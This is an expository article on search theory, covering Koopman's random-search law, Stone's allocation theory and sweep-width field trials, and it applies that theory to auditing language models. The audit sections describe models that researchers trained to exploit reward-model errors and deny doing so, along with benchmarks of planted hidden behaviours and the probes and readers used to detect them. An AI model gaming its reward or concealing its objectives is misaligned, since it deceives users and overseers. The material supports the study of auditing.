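# Optimal allocation of search effort, from Koopman's random-search law to Stone's theory, and its use in auditing neural networks

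## The search problem, and what it means to search a neural network

Search theory is the branch of operations research (the mathematical study of how organisations run their operations) that studies how to look for things. A searcher does not know where an object is, has limited time or money, and can look in the right place and still miss it. The fundamental problem, as de Guenin put it in *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961), is to allocate a given amount of search effort to maximise the overall probability of finding the object. For most of the theory's history, the object was a submarine, a wreck, a mine or a person in the water. Researchers now face the same kind of problem when they examine a neural network for an objective that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal.

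Search theory began in the Second World War, when the US Navy needed to find German submarines. The Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group, led by Philip Morse, reported to Admiral Ernest King, the Chief of Naval Operations. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) reports that by the spring of 1942 the group had already developed several concepts still in use, including sweep width, which expresses a sensor's detecting power as a single length. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in the group, wrote up its results in a 1946 report, *Search and Screening*, which the Navy kept confidential until 1958. Much of the material appeared openly in three papers in 1956 and 1957. *The Theory of Search. I. Kinematic Bases* (Koopman, 1956) divided the subject into three topics: the motions of searcher and target, the behaviour of the detecting instrument (eye, radar, sonar) on a single pass, and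 the overall probability of contact, including how to raise it by directing the search better. The third topic includes how to divide a search budget, which Koopman addressed in the last paper of the series, *The Theory of Search* (1957).

Lawrence Stone gave the theory its general and rigorous form in *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975), which won the Lanchester Prize for operations research. He had come to the subject through the search for the lost nuclear submarine *Scorpion*. Samuelson recounts in *Optimal search for moving targets* that Stone spent seven weeks of 1968 on a ship near the Azores, using a book of tables, a slide rule and a small desktop calculator to advise on where to look. The wreck was found within 200 yards of the cell that the analysts had marked on their map as most probable.

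### The elements of a search

The searcher divides the space into cells, such as the squares of a grid on a chart. Each cell i gets a prior mass p_i, the probability before searching that the target is there, given that it exists. These masses add up to 1. The searcher then applies an amount of effort x_i to each cell i. Effort can be discrete, like separate looks or scans, or continuous, like hours or length of track. Each unit of effort in cell i uses c_i of the search's total budget K.

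The detection function b_i(x_i) is the probability of finding the target with effort x_i in cell i, given that the target is there. If each look independently has a 0.5 chance of finding it, the probability of detection is 0.5 after one look, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. For continuous effort, Koopman used the exponential function 1 − exp(−α_i x_i), where α_i is the detection rate of cell i.

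Put together, the probability that the search finds the target is

P = Σ p_i b_i(x_i), subject to Σ c_i x_i ≤ K.

The miss probability, m = 1 − P, is the chance that the whole search fails to find a target that exists. The prior mass in the sum is a belief about the target, while the detection function describes how well the sensor works in a particular place. A searcher can be badly wrong about one and right about the other.

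Maximising P is the usual aim, though Richardson lists others. In a "whereabouts" search, the searcher can also succeed by guessing the target's location correctly after failing to find it. Joseph Kadane showed that in many such cases the best plan is to leave the most probable cell unsearched, divide the effort among the others, and guess the unsearched cell if the search finds nothing.

### A failed look, and the two questions it bears on

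A small example shows how a search changes the map. A target is in cell A with probability 0.6 and in cell B with probability 0.4. If the target is in A, one look there finds it with probability 0.5. The searcher looks in A and finds nothing.

There are two ways this can happen. Either the target was in A and the look missed it, which has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or the target was in B all along, which has probability 0.4. The total is 0.7. By Bayes' theorem the probability of A is now 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, and that of B is 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. In general, after a failed look in cell i with detection probability b,

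- the searched cell goes from p_i to p_i(1 − b)/(1 − p_i b);
- every other cell j goes from p_j to p_j/(1 − p_i b).

So the probability that the target is in A falls without reaching zero, and the probability that it is in B rises, although nobody has looked there. If a look in B takes the same effort as a look in A and is just as likely to find the target if it is there, the next look should be in B.

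Suppose the searcher takes that look, also with a one-half chance of detection, and again finds nothing. The surviving weights are 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4, the values the map started with. The two failed looks have not changed the searcher's opinion of where the target is. But they are some evidence that there is no target, because a target that existed would have escaped both looks only half the time (0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, the miss probability m).

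That information bears on whether there is a target at all. Everything on the map is conditional on a target existing, so the searcher needs a separate number, π, for the prior probability that one exists. A searcher who set π at one half should lower that probability to one third after these two failures.

Nobody needed π in the search for the *Scorpion*, because the submarine had certainly sunk somewhere. According to Samuelson, the American analysts who worked on clearing unexploded ordnance from the Suez Canal in 1974 treated the job first as a search problem, then as a clearance problem, and finally as a problem of estimating how well they had cleared the canal. Ships were going to sail through it, so once the search stopped finding ordnance, the analysts had to judge how likely it was that some remained. An audit of a neural network before release raises much the same problem.

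### What an auditor looks for, and with what

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. It first turns the text into vectors (lists of numbers), which enter the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens this stream to a highway from input to output that each layer reads from and adds to. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the main components of a layer (or block) are an attention sublayer, which mixes information across tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. The numbers inside the network while it processes a text are called its activations. An auditor learns little from reading them one neuron at a time, because a single MLP neuron typically fires for several unrelated kinds of input.

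Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) defines an alignment audit as a systematic investigation into whether a model is pursuing hidden objectives. To create a model to practise on, the company's researchers taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about 52 invented errors of reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. One of these errors was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, even when it was unsuitable. The researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and found that it exploited the other five as well, which suggested a general objective of getting high scores. They also trained it never to admit this, so a user would see chocolate in an omelette recipe and get only a vague explanation for it.

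A planted behaviour is one that researchers deliberately train into a model to test auditing methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with 14 planted behaviours across them, from flattery to secret geopolitical loyalties. Every one of these models is known to contain a target, so success on them measures how well an auditor identifies the behaviour. A developer with a new model does not know whether there is a target to find.

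Auditors have several kinds of instrument:

- Prompting means sending the model inputs and reading what comes back. In one variant, prefilling, the auditor also writes the opening words of the model's reply.
- A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property of the text or the model's state from its activations.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into thousands of features, units that are easier to interpret than neurons and that an auditor can browse.
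- Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, to push its output in some direction, for instance towards honesty.
- An activation-reading model is a language model trained to turn another model's activations into text. The activation oracles of Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, answer questions about activations. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, write free descriptions, from which a second network has to be able to rebuild the original activation.

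### Cells and effort in a network

The correspondence with a search at sea runs roughly as follows.

| Element | At sea | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Wreck, submarine, mine | Hidden objective or behaviour |
| Cell | Square of a grid | Layer, component, type of representation, triggering context |
| Prior mass p_i | Scenarios for the loss, drift | Knowledge of the training data, earlier audits, judgement |
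| Effort x_i | Hours, track length, scans | Prompts, features inspected, tokens, analyst hours |
| Source of the detection function | Trials of the sensor | Trials on planted behaviours |
| Budget K | Ship and aircraft time | Computation and staff time |

The contexts that trigger a behaviour are the closest equivalent to the cells of a search chart. Some of the planted behaviours in AuditBench show up in many ordinary responses, and others may surface only in specific contexts. An auditor who talks to a model about cooking for a week spends no effort on the cell where it favours one country over another. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditing agent Petri on each model with its 106 default seed instructions, which they note cover a fairly narrow set of scenarios, largely opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Petri therefore made many looks but put most of them in a few cells.

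For anyone who reads activations, each layer is a cell to search. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, and evaluated them on the halfway layer. The natural language autoencoders likewise read one middle-to-late layer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an autoencoder to change the rhyme that a model was planning, the change worked only about half the time. They suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread across tokens, or that their reconstruction was imperfect. At a single layer, an auditor can also choose among raw activations, sparse-autoencoder features, and the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning.

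Effort is easier to count, but it comes in units that do not convert into one another. The AuditBench investigator, itself a language model, gets 25,000 tokens per investigation and must then submit ten predictions of the hidden behaviour, which makes this a whereabouts search with ten guesses. The benchmark's sparse-autoencoder tool takes 50 prompts and extracts the top 50 features at each token position. In Anthropic's exercise, the best team located the revealing training data after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a natural language autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, which rules out running it over every token of a long transcript. The cost c_i expresses all of these in either money or time, and an auditor has to choose which before comparing plans.

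Treating an audit as a search over cells is a modelling choice that fits some cases better than others. A wreck lies in one grid square, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the computations behind a network's behaviour may be distributed across many components. A hidden objective could leave readable traces in a dozen layers, so that finding any one would be enough, or it could be impossible to read from any single component. In either case, probabilities that sum to 1 over the layers have no obvious meaning. An auditor can still use them by defining p_i as the probability that the behaviour is easiest to detect in cell i, but that probability is harder to judge.

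The inputs are the larger difficulty. Koopman objected to subjective probabilities, but Stone told Samuelson that the theory is hard to apply without them. The probability map for the *Scorpion* search came from scenarios that experts had described in a meeting. *On the true detection probability* (2023) explains that the real chance of success depends on where the target is, the detection function and the effort spent at that spot. The searcher's prior affects that chance only by influencing where the effort goes. A uniformly optimal plan maximises the searcher's own estimate of the detection probability at every moment of the search, but it need not maximise the true probability, as *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) notes.

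Auditors cannot directly measure the prior for a new model, but they can measure a method's detection function by planting behaviours and counting how often the method finds them. They have to do this for each kind of target, because an average can hide a kind that the method misses. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles given further training on activations from models with a secret word could become unable to read particular concepts.

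A failed behavioural test doesn't prove that a capability is absent, but it does lower the probability that it is present, by an amount that depends on how often such a test would detect it. Barez and colleagues' statement that behavioural tests "can only confirm presence" of a capability is therefore right about proof but too strong about belief. In the example with cells A and B, the fall in A's probability from 0.6 to 0.43 depended on the one-half chance that a look in A would find a target there. If that chance were really one in twenty, A's probability should have fallen only to 0.59, and a searcher who assumed one half would have moved to B while A was still more likely to contain the target.

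## The random-search law and what it assumes

In the example with cells A and B, the searcher already knew how likely a look was to succeed. Koopman had to work that out for ships and aircraft from the length of their path and the reach of their lookouts. Under his random-search law, a search finds a target in the area with probability 1 − exp(−C), where the coverage factor C is the ratio of the area effectively swept to the area being searched. The exponential detection function of the previous section comes from this law. The law describes a searcher who wanders over the area without a pattern, but planners also use it as a cautious estimate for searches that follow one.

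### The derivation

A target lies somewhere in an area A, and a searcher travels a path of length L through that area. The sensor has sweep width W (the next section covers how to measure it). In the simplest case, the sensor detects every target within W/2 on either side of the path and none farther away. Koopman's derivation then takes four steps.

1. Cut the path into N pieces of length L/N, short compared with the whole path but long compared with the sensor's range, so that each piece is nearly straight.
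2. Each piece sweeps a strip of area WL/N. A target that is equally likely to be anywhere in A lies in that strip with probability WL/(NA), so the piece misses it with probability 1 − WL/(NA).
3. If the pieces lie independently of one another, the probability that all of them miss is the product (1 − WL/(NA))^N.
4. As N grows, this product approaches exp(−WL/A), so the probability of detection is P = 1 − exp(−WL/A).

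The product WL is the search effort, in units of area, and the coverage factor is C = WL/A. An aircraft with a sweep width of 2 nautical miles that flies 100 nautical miles inside an area of 200 square nautical miles reaches C = 1. Its strips add up to the whole area, but randomly placed strips overlap, so it has only a 63% chance of finding the target. The strips leave about 37% of the area unswept, cover another 37% once, and cover the remaining 26% twice or more.

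When effort x_i is measured as path length, the detection rate of a cell is α_i = W_i/A_i, its sweep width divided by its area. The miss probability at coverage C is m = exp(−C), so each additional unit of coverage divides it by e, about 2.7. A searcher needs C = 3 for a 95% chance of detection and C = 4.6 for 99%.

The sharp range limit simplifies the argument, but the result doesn't depend on it. In *Search Theory* (1974), Philip Morse, who had led the wartime group, gave a version for any lateral range curve p(x), the probability of detecting a target whose closest distance to the path is x. The target has probability (L/N)dx/A of lying in a strip of width dx at distance x from a piece of the path. Multiplying by p(x) and summing over all distances gives the probability of detecting the target from that piece, which is L/(NA) times the area under the curve. The sweep width W is defined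 as that area. In a random search, a short-range sensor that rarely misses is therefore as good as a long-range one that often misses, if their sweep widths are the same.

The law also applies where there is no path, as when the eye scans a scene in separate fixations of a quarter to half a second. If each fixation independently finds the target with probability g, then n of them find it with probability 1 − (1 − g)^n, which is close to 1 − exp(−ng) when g is small. Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, treated this independence as particular to visual detection and cautioned that his methods depended on it.

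Morse applied the formula to someone looking for a book on shelves in no particular order. The chance of finding it within t minutes among N books is about 1 − exp(−ρt/N), where ρ is usually between 100 and 200 books a minute. At 150 a minute, searching 1,500 books for ten minutes gives a 63% chance. Morse found that false alarms, where the reader stops to check a title that looks right but isn't, lower ρ but leave the search essentially random.

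### What each assumption contributes

The derivation assumes a uniformly distributed target, independent pieces of path, no planned spacing between them, and a sensor that works equally well throughout.

The first of these can be relaxed if the pieces of path are themselves spread uniformly over A. Each point, except those near the edge, then has the same chance of being covered, so the law holds wherever in A the target is. The searcher's estimate of the detection probability also equals the true one, which is not so in general for the optimal plans discussed in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*. But the target does have to be inside A. J. R. Frost's introduction to the subject for the US Coast Guard, *The Theory of Search: A Simplified Explanation* (1996), separates the probability that the area contains the target from the probability of detecting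 it if it is there. With a containment probability of 0.8 and C = 1, the search succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.63, or about 0.51.

Multiplying the probabilities of missing the target requires the misses to be independent. A searcher with a sharp-range sensor who flies the same leg ten times has covered ten times the distance but is no more likely to find a stationary target than after the first pass. All ten legs would still be counted in the formula. Independence can also fail in the searcher's favour. A searcher who deliberately spaces the tracks so that the strips don't overlap finds the target more often than the law predicts, so the derivation has to exclude planned spacing.

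Detection power can vary over time or between places. If a lookout tires during the search, and the tiredness is unrelated to where the aircraft is, the law still holds with the average sweep width along the path. Variation between places lowers the detection probability even if the average sweep width stays the same. Suppose a searcher covers the whole area evenly, but W is three times as large over one half as over the other. If the average coverage is 1, coverage is 1.5 in the easy half and 0.5 in the hard half. The detection probabilities are 78% and 39%, which average 59%, compared with 63% for a constant W. The hard half loses more than the easy half gains because the detection curve flattens as coverage rises.

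### The objection that no real path fits the derivation

Koopman required independence only between portions of the path that are "not too near" one another, but step 4 cuts the path into ever shorter pieces, so neighbouring pieces become arbitrarily close. Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, showed that these two conditions conflict, because the limit requires the searcher's positions at any two moments to be independent, however close together the moments are. No continuous path has this property, since a ship cannot be in one corner of the area and an instant later in the opposite one.

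Shubert replaced the assumption with a Wiener process, the continuous version of a random walk in which the searcher is equally likely to step to any neighbouring spot. Shubert analysed search along a line, such as a narrow strait. At the start of the search, the probability of detection grew with the square root of time, rather than in proportion to time as in Koopman's formula. The average time to detection rose roughly with the square of the strait's length, so doubling the length would make the search take about four times as long, compared with twice as long under Koopman's law. Shubert conceded that no craft could follow a Wiener path either, because such a path has no definite direction at any point.

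This objection to the limit is sound, but it matters less for the formula, which is a good approximation long before the pieces become too short. At C = 1, ten independent pieces give a detection probability of 65% and a hundred give 63.4%, against 63.2% in the limit. A few dozen pieces are therefore enough, if each is long compared with the sensor's range and they are roughly independent.

Simulations support this reading. Abd El-Fadeel (1985), in *A Mathematical Model for Calculating Non-Detection Probability of a Random Tour Target*, simulated a fixed sensor at the centre of a square and a target that moved in straight legs, turned in a random direction at random times and bounced off the edges. Detection depends only on the distance between sensor and target, so the results also apply to a moving searcher and a fixed target. In the base case, the square was 100 nautical miles on a side,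 the sensor's detection radius was 10 miles and the target's speed was 10 knots. For these values, Koopman's law predicts a detection rate of 0.02 per hour.

With one turn every ten hours on average, a typical leg was as long as the square was wide, and the simulated rate was 0.0224. With one turn an hour, legs were about as long as the sensor's radius and the rate fell to 0.0145. At ten turns an hour it was 0.0029, because the target kept going back over the same ground. After 100 hours, coverage calculated from distance travelled is 2, for which the law gives an 86% chance of detection. The fitted rates imply chances of about 90%, 77% and 28%, respectively.

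Across about 300 such experiments, the probability of remaining undetected stayed close to an exponential curve. But the detection rate can be a small fraction of the rate the law gives, so an exponential shape in detection records is weak evidence that the law holds.

### Planned sweeps

The usual alternative to random search is to follow parallel tracks a distance S apart, which gives C = W/S. With tracks 2W apart, a sharp-range sensor covers half the area and has an even chance of finding the target. With tracks W apart, the swept strips just meet and detection is certain.

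Human lookouts have no such sharp limit. In Koopman's inverse-cube model of sighting from an aircraft, the chance of spotting a ship's wake in one glimpse is proportional to the wake's apparent size, which is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the distance. Parallel sweeps then find the target with probability erf(√π C/2), where erf is the error function familiar from the normal distribution.

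Frost also analyzed sensors that detect a target with a fixed probability anywhere within a wide band. If that probability is 0.25, the band must be 4W wide for the sweep width to be W. At C = 1, every point is then within reach of four tracks, so the detection probability is 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%. The table compares these searches at equal coverage.

| Search | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
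| Parallel sweeps, sharp range limit | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Parallel sweeps, probability 0.5 across a band 2W wide | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| Parallel sweeps, inverse-cube sighting | 47% | 79% | 99% |
| Parallel sweeps, probability 0.25 across a band 4W wide | 44% | 68% | 90% |
| Random search | 39% | 63% | 86% |

Careful spacing helps more when the sensor is reliable at close range. As the band becomes wider and the chance of detection within it smaller, the result for parallel sweeps approaches the random-search law. This happens because the bands overlap heavily, so each point gets many weak, independent looks and the exact position of the tracks matters little.

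The differences between the rows are larger when measured in effort. To reach a 79% chance of detection, a sharp-range sensor needs C = 0.79, an inverse-cube lookout needs 1.0, and a random search needs 1.56. The random search therefore takes nearly twice the effort of the sharp-range sensor and 56% more than the inverse-cube lookout.

The advantage also disappears if the searcher cannot keep to the tracks. Position errors make the lateral range curve lower and wider without changing its area, so W stays the same while the benefit of spacing shrinks. Frost's rule is to use the random-search formula once the standard deviation of the sideways error is at least W. Morse was more pessimistic and held that a parallel pattern falls back to the exponential law as soon as random deflections disorganise it at all. Frost's rule fits the mathematics better, since an error much smaller than W hardly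 changes the curve. Morse still recommended parallel sweeps wherever a searcher can manage them.

The inverse-cube figures are uncertain. Search and rescue manuals had relied on that curve for many years, but Frost notes that nobody had confirmed that the model described visual detection in any situation, and that it tends to overestimate the chance of detection for small objects or in poor conditions.

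### Whether random search is a floor

The table suggests that 1 − exp(−C) can be treated as a minimum for any planned search. Frost describes the random curve as a lower bound on what to expect of organised searches, and Koopman wrote that all actual situations fall between it and the curve for a sharp-range sensor. Frost adds an exception for systematic errors, such as using a pattern designed for a stationary object to search for a drifting one. The pattern flown relative to the object can then be quite different from the one the planner intended.

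Uneven effort is a simpler way to fall below the supposed floor. Suppose a searcher has enough effort for C = 1 over the whole area, but spends it all at random on one half. Coverage is 2 in that half and zero in the other, so

P = ½(1 − exp(−2)) + ½(0) = 43%.

Concentrating the same effort on a quarter of the area lowers the probability of success to 25%. Even a sharp-range sensor that makes perfectly spaced sweeps over half the area, and so finds everything there, has only a 50% chance of success, compared with 63% for searching the whole area randomly but evenly.

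Morse gave the general argument for spreading effort evenly when the target is equally likely to be anywhere. If a searcher moves a little effort from one part of the area to an equal part with the same coverage, the part that gains effort adds less to the probability of detection than the other part loses, because returns diminish. A searcher with good reason to expect the target in one half should favour that half, by an amount that the theory of allocation determines.

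The random-search law therefore gives a lower bound on the probability of detection for a searcher who spreads effort evenly over an area that contains the target, does not keep going back over the same ground, and uses the correct W. If the true W is half the assumed value, the detection probability at a nominal C = 1 is 39%. Morse warned that covering an area uniformly requires a fair amount of planning and control even when the individual tracks are random.

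### Independent looks in an audit

An audit has no path through an area, so the useful version of the theory is the one for separate looks. Forrest (1975), in *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling*, gives it in a general form,

P = 1 − (1 − g_1)(1 − g_2)…(1 − g_n),

where g_i is the probability that look i finds the target, given that all the earlier looks have failed. This formula holds whether or not the looks are independent. If they are independent and equally good, every g_i has the same value g, and the formula becomes the random-search law with C = ng for small g. An auditor can therefore judge whether the law applies by asking how much chance the next look has after a run of failures.

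Prompts drawn independently from a broad range of situations come closest to random search. Suppose a hidden behaviour shows up in response to 1% of such prompts, and the auditor always recognises it. A hundred prompts then give C = 1 and a 63% chance of finding it. Now suppose the hundred prompts are ten questions, each worded in ten ways, and every wording of a question gives the same result. The auditor has in effect run only ten independent tests, with about a 10% chance of finding the behaviour. Real paraphrases will fall somewhere between these cases. The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows the 1% figure. Otherwise, each failure makes it more likely that the behaviour is hard to find.

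Fresh samples, by contrast, are independent looks at a model's response to one prompt. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an auditor can send it the same prompt many times and get different replies. This helps if the behaviour appears only some of the time. If the behaviour needs a trigger that the prompt does not contain, more samples will not reveal it. Sampling only that prompt is then like spending all the search effort on part of the area.

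Successive questions in one conversation are also less independent than questions in separate ones, because the model's earlier answers influence its later ones. They resemble neighbouring stretches of a ship's track, which Koopman excluded with his "not too near" condition. An auditing agent that adapts to what it has seen may do better than random search if it avoids areas it has already searched, or worse if it keeps returning to the same suspicion.

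Rerunning a deterministic probe on the same data does not raise the chance of detection. It computes the same scores each time, so if the first run missed the target, every later g_i is zero. If one run has a 30% chance of finding the target, an auditor who treats ten runs as independent would calculate a 97% chance of detection, when it is still 30%. Running the probe on new texts adds looks if the first run missed because of the texts. But if the training examples trained the probe to recognise the wrong property, it can miss the target on every text. Training a second probe on the same examples from a different random starting point may help a little, but the two probes are likely to miss many of the same targets.

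Other parts of an audit can be systematic, because an auditor can check every document in a training set, or every feature in a sparse autoencoder, exactly once. *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets* describes the same contrast for people scanning a display, with memory-free search at one extreme and exhaustive search at the other. If one item among N contains the target and the searcher always recognises it, memory-free search takes N looks on average, while exhaustive search takes (N + 1)/2. After N looks, an exhaustive searcher is certain to have found the target, while a memory-free searcher has found it with probability of about 63% when N is large.

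Most of that advantage depends on recognising the target the first time it is seen. An analyst who notices a revealing feature only a quarter of the time, independently on each reading, has a 68% chance of finding it in four complete passes. The same number of readings chosen at random gives a 63% chance. These figures match the last two rows of the table at C = 1.

Nor does a complete pass over a list, such as Petri's default seed instructions, give any coverage outside it.

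## Measuring sweep width

The random-search law depends on the sweep width W, which researchers can't measure directly. They estimate it by placing targets at known locations, sending searchers past them, and counting detections and misses. An auditing method needs the same kind of trial before anyone can quantify what it would have found.

### The lateral range curve

As in Morse's version of the random-search law, W is the area under the lateral range curve p(x), the probability of detecting a target at lateral range x (its closest distance to the searcher's path). Counting both sides of the path,

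W = ∫ p(x) dx.

Every target has a lateral range, so detections and misses can go on the same scale. The distance at which the searcher sees a target does not allow this because, as Robe and Frost (2002) point out in *A Method for Determining Effective Sweep Widths For Land Searches*, a target that the searcher walks past without noticing has no such distance.

If targets are spread evenly over the ground, a searcher detects, on average, as many targets farther than W/2 from the path as they miss closer in. The total area under the detection curve p(x) is W. If detection were certain within W/2 on each side of the path, the area under the curve over that strip would also be W. Misses reduce the area over the strip by ∫ (1 − p(x)) dx, taken across the strip, so the area outside the strip must equal that integral.

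Suppose a searcher detects 90% of the targets within 10 m of the path, 60% of those between 10 and 20 m, 30% between 20 and 30 m, 10% between 30 and 40 m, and none beyond that. Then

W = 2 × 10 × (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 38 m.

Half the sweep width is 19 m. If there is one target per metre of lateral range, the searcher misses on average 1 target in the first 10 m on each side and 3.6 in the next 9 m, for a total of 4.6. Beyond 19 m, the searcher detects on average 0.6 + 3 + 1 = 4.6 targets on each side.

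If the searcher covers 20 km of track in 1 square kilometre, the coverage factor is C = 0.038 × 20 / 1 = 0.76, and the random-search law gives a 53% chance of detection. A planner who knew only that targets were visible up to 40 m away, and took W to be 80 m, would calculate C = 1.6 and an 80% chance. Planners at sea used to make a milder version of this mistake because, according to Robe and Frost, the data available until the late 1970s mostly recorded maximum detection ranges. This made their estimates of W and of the chance of detection too high.

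### How a field experiment works

The U.S. Coast Guard began to replace those data in 1978. *Analysis of Visual Detection Performance (Fall 1978 Experiment)* describes the first trial, which ran for nearly four weeks in Block Island Sound. Cutters, small boats, helicopters and aeroplanes searched for white 16-foot boats that researchers had anchored at chosen places. A microwave ranging system located searchers and targets accurately enough to work out the lateral range of every target, whether or not the crew had detected it. The researchers could then plot detection probability against lateral range and integrate the curve to get W. The Coast Guard added life rafts as targets in later trials.

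Land search had nothing comparable. Cooper, Frost and Robe (2003), in *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, found no sign of a comprehensive attempt to apply search theory to land search, and recommended experiments to measure W.

Robe and Frost had already written a procedure that volunteers could follow. The organisers mark a track through one type of terrain, long enough for one to four hours of searching. To estimate how far away each kind of object is visible, they walk away from it until it disappears and towards it until it reappears, and average eight such distances. Then they place 10 to 40 objects along the track. They use random numbers to choose each object's position along the track and its distance to the side, up to one and a half times the average visible distance. Whoever places an object must leave it at the chosen spot even if a log hides it, and must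 step off the track far enough from the object that no footprints lead to it.

Searchers walk the track one at a time, each with a recorder. They don't know where the objects are or how many there are. They keep to the track and report anything they would investigate in a real search. The recorder notes the time, direction and estimated distance of each report and shows no reaction. Afterwards, analysts match the reports to the objects. Each pairing of a searcher with an object is one detection opportunity, scored as a detection or a miss at a known lateral range.

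To find W, the analysts plot two running totals against lateral range. One adds up the misses from the track outwards, and the other adds up the detections from the farthest object inwards. The lines cross at a lateral range of W/2. This shortcut works only if the objects are spread fairly evenly over lateral range and some lie so far out that hardly anyone sees them.

The first demonstration took place near Logan, West Virginia, in June 2002. Thirty-two searchers walked a 2.25 km trail past 12 fluorescent orange gloves and 9 black rubbish bags filled with balloons, which gave 384 detection opportunities for gloves and 288 for bags. The crossing points gave W = 36 m for gloves and W = 58 m for bags. Nine searchers missed a glove that lay two metres from the trail. The method nearly failed for the bags because the organisers had underestimated how far away they were visible and placed them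 too close to the trail, so the two lines crossed only in the last segment of the graph.

### The land trials

In *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue* (2004), Koester, Cooper and colleagues repeated the experiment in five places, with a total of 116 searchers and 3,813 detection opportunities. Their main targets were adult-sized manikins made of cardboard boxes and dressed in coveralls. The most visible wore white with an orange vest, the next most visible wore blue, and the least visible wore green. In two trials they also put out small clues, an orange glove or a white hat. The table gives W in metres, with the number of detection opportunities in brackets.

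| Trial | Searchers | White and orange | Blue | Green | Glove or hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenandoah, Virginia, winter | 32 | 142 (128) | 106 (384) | – | – |
| Lansdowne, Virginia, summer | 31 | 73 (434) | 54 (403) | 31 (434) | – |
| Mount Diablo, California, summer | 17 | 82 (255) | 61 (306) | 16 (187) | 20 (204) |
| Lincoln Forest, New Mexico, spring | 20 | 62 (198) | 67 (182) | – | – |
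| Gifford Pinchot Forest, Washington, late spring | 16 | 36 (185) | 32 (183) | 17 (165) | 8 (165) |

The largest figure, 142 m, is the least reliable because the Shenandoah course had only four white and orange manikins. Koester and colleagues warn against using it in real searches until someone has confirmed it.

They also concluded that W becomes stable after about 100 detection opportunities. This held at Lansdowne, where each estimate was within 2 m of its final value after seven searchers. They report similar stability in California, but their figures there don't support this for the white and orange manikin, whose W was 70 m after 105 opportunities and rose to 82 m by the end. All the searchers in a trial also walk past the same objects, so adding searchers averages out differences between people but not accidents in where the objects lie. At Logan, one glove 41 m from the trail happened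 to lie in sunlit grass across a ravine, and 25 of the 32 people saw it. When Robe and Frost counted its detections as misses, W fell from 36 to 33 m by the crossing-point method, and from 40 to 33 m by the area under the curve. The 434 opportunities at Lansdowne came from only 14 manikins of each kind, so they are much weaker evidence than 434 separate placements would be.

Full experiments take many volunteers, so search planners want a quicker way to estimate W. In *Use of the Visual Range of Detection to Estimate Effective Sweep Width* (2014), Chiacchia, Frost and colleagues compared W with the visual range of detection, R_d, in ten North American experiments. On average W was about 1.645 R_d, and R_d accounted for 83% of the variation in W. They suggest estimating W by multiplying R_d by 1.8 for highly visible objects, 1.6 for moderately visible ones and 1.1 for those that are hard to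 see.

The rule is less accurate for a single site than the overall correlation suggests. In Koester and colleagues' trials, people walking towards a blue manikin first saw it at an average of 27 m in Washington and 29 m in California. Multiplying these distances by 1.6 gives 43 m and 46 m, but the measured values of W were 32 m and 61 m. The rule is weakest for objects that are hard to see, for which R_d explained only 32% of the variation.

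### What changes sweep width

W depends most on terrain and target. For the blue manikin, it was 106 m in leafless winter woods in Virginia and 32 m in dense forest in Washington. In California, W was five times as large for the white and orange manikin as for the green one. With 20 km of track in a square kilometre, this gives an 81% chance of detecting the white and orange manikin and a 27% chance of detecting the green one. The order of visibility can also change between sites. In New Mexico the blue manikin was slightly easier to find than the orange one, and Koester and colleagues suggest that rust-coloured ground and patches of sunlight may have camouflaged the orange and white.

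How differences between searchers affect detection is less certain. Three people who reported feeling drowsy at the end found 8% fewer of the most visible manikins than alert searchers did, but 42% fewer of the blue and 51% fewer of the green. Three people are too few to estimate the size of this effect reliably, though it makes sense that tiredness would matter more when the target is hard to see. Six colour-blind men did slightly worse on orange targets and better on green ones. Park rangers and trackers did better than average, taller people found more, and performance rose with age up to about 40. Walking speed made no apparent difference between 1 and 3 km/h.

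Contrary to what Koester and colleagues had expected, neither the number of searches a person had taken part in (47 on average) nor their years of service predicted how many objects they found. Technique seemed to matter more. The best searchers stopped every short distance and looked in all directions, while many others never looked behind them. On one course, everyone noticed a set of fresh animal bones beside the track, but many missed an orange glove close by. The organisers didn't record technique systematically, so these remain impressions.

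The U.S. Coast Guard's *A Simple Guide to Conducting Ground Search and Rescue Detection Experiments* (2006) recommends isolating the effect of one condition by running two trials, one in the best conditions and one in a condition such as twilight or rain. The five land trials weren't designed this way, so their comparisons between kinds of searcher may mix several causes, such as height and age, since the shorter searchers were often teenagers.

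### Why not ask the searchers?

Many land-search teams have asked returning searchers to estimate what share of the targets they would have found, instead of measuring sweep width. Koester and colleagues asked their participants the same question and compared the estimates with the results. Of the estimates, 48% were more than ten percentage points too high, 30% were more than ten points too low, and only 22% were within ten points. The average error was 23 points for the most visible manikin and 25 for the blue one.

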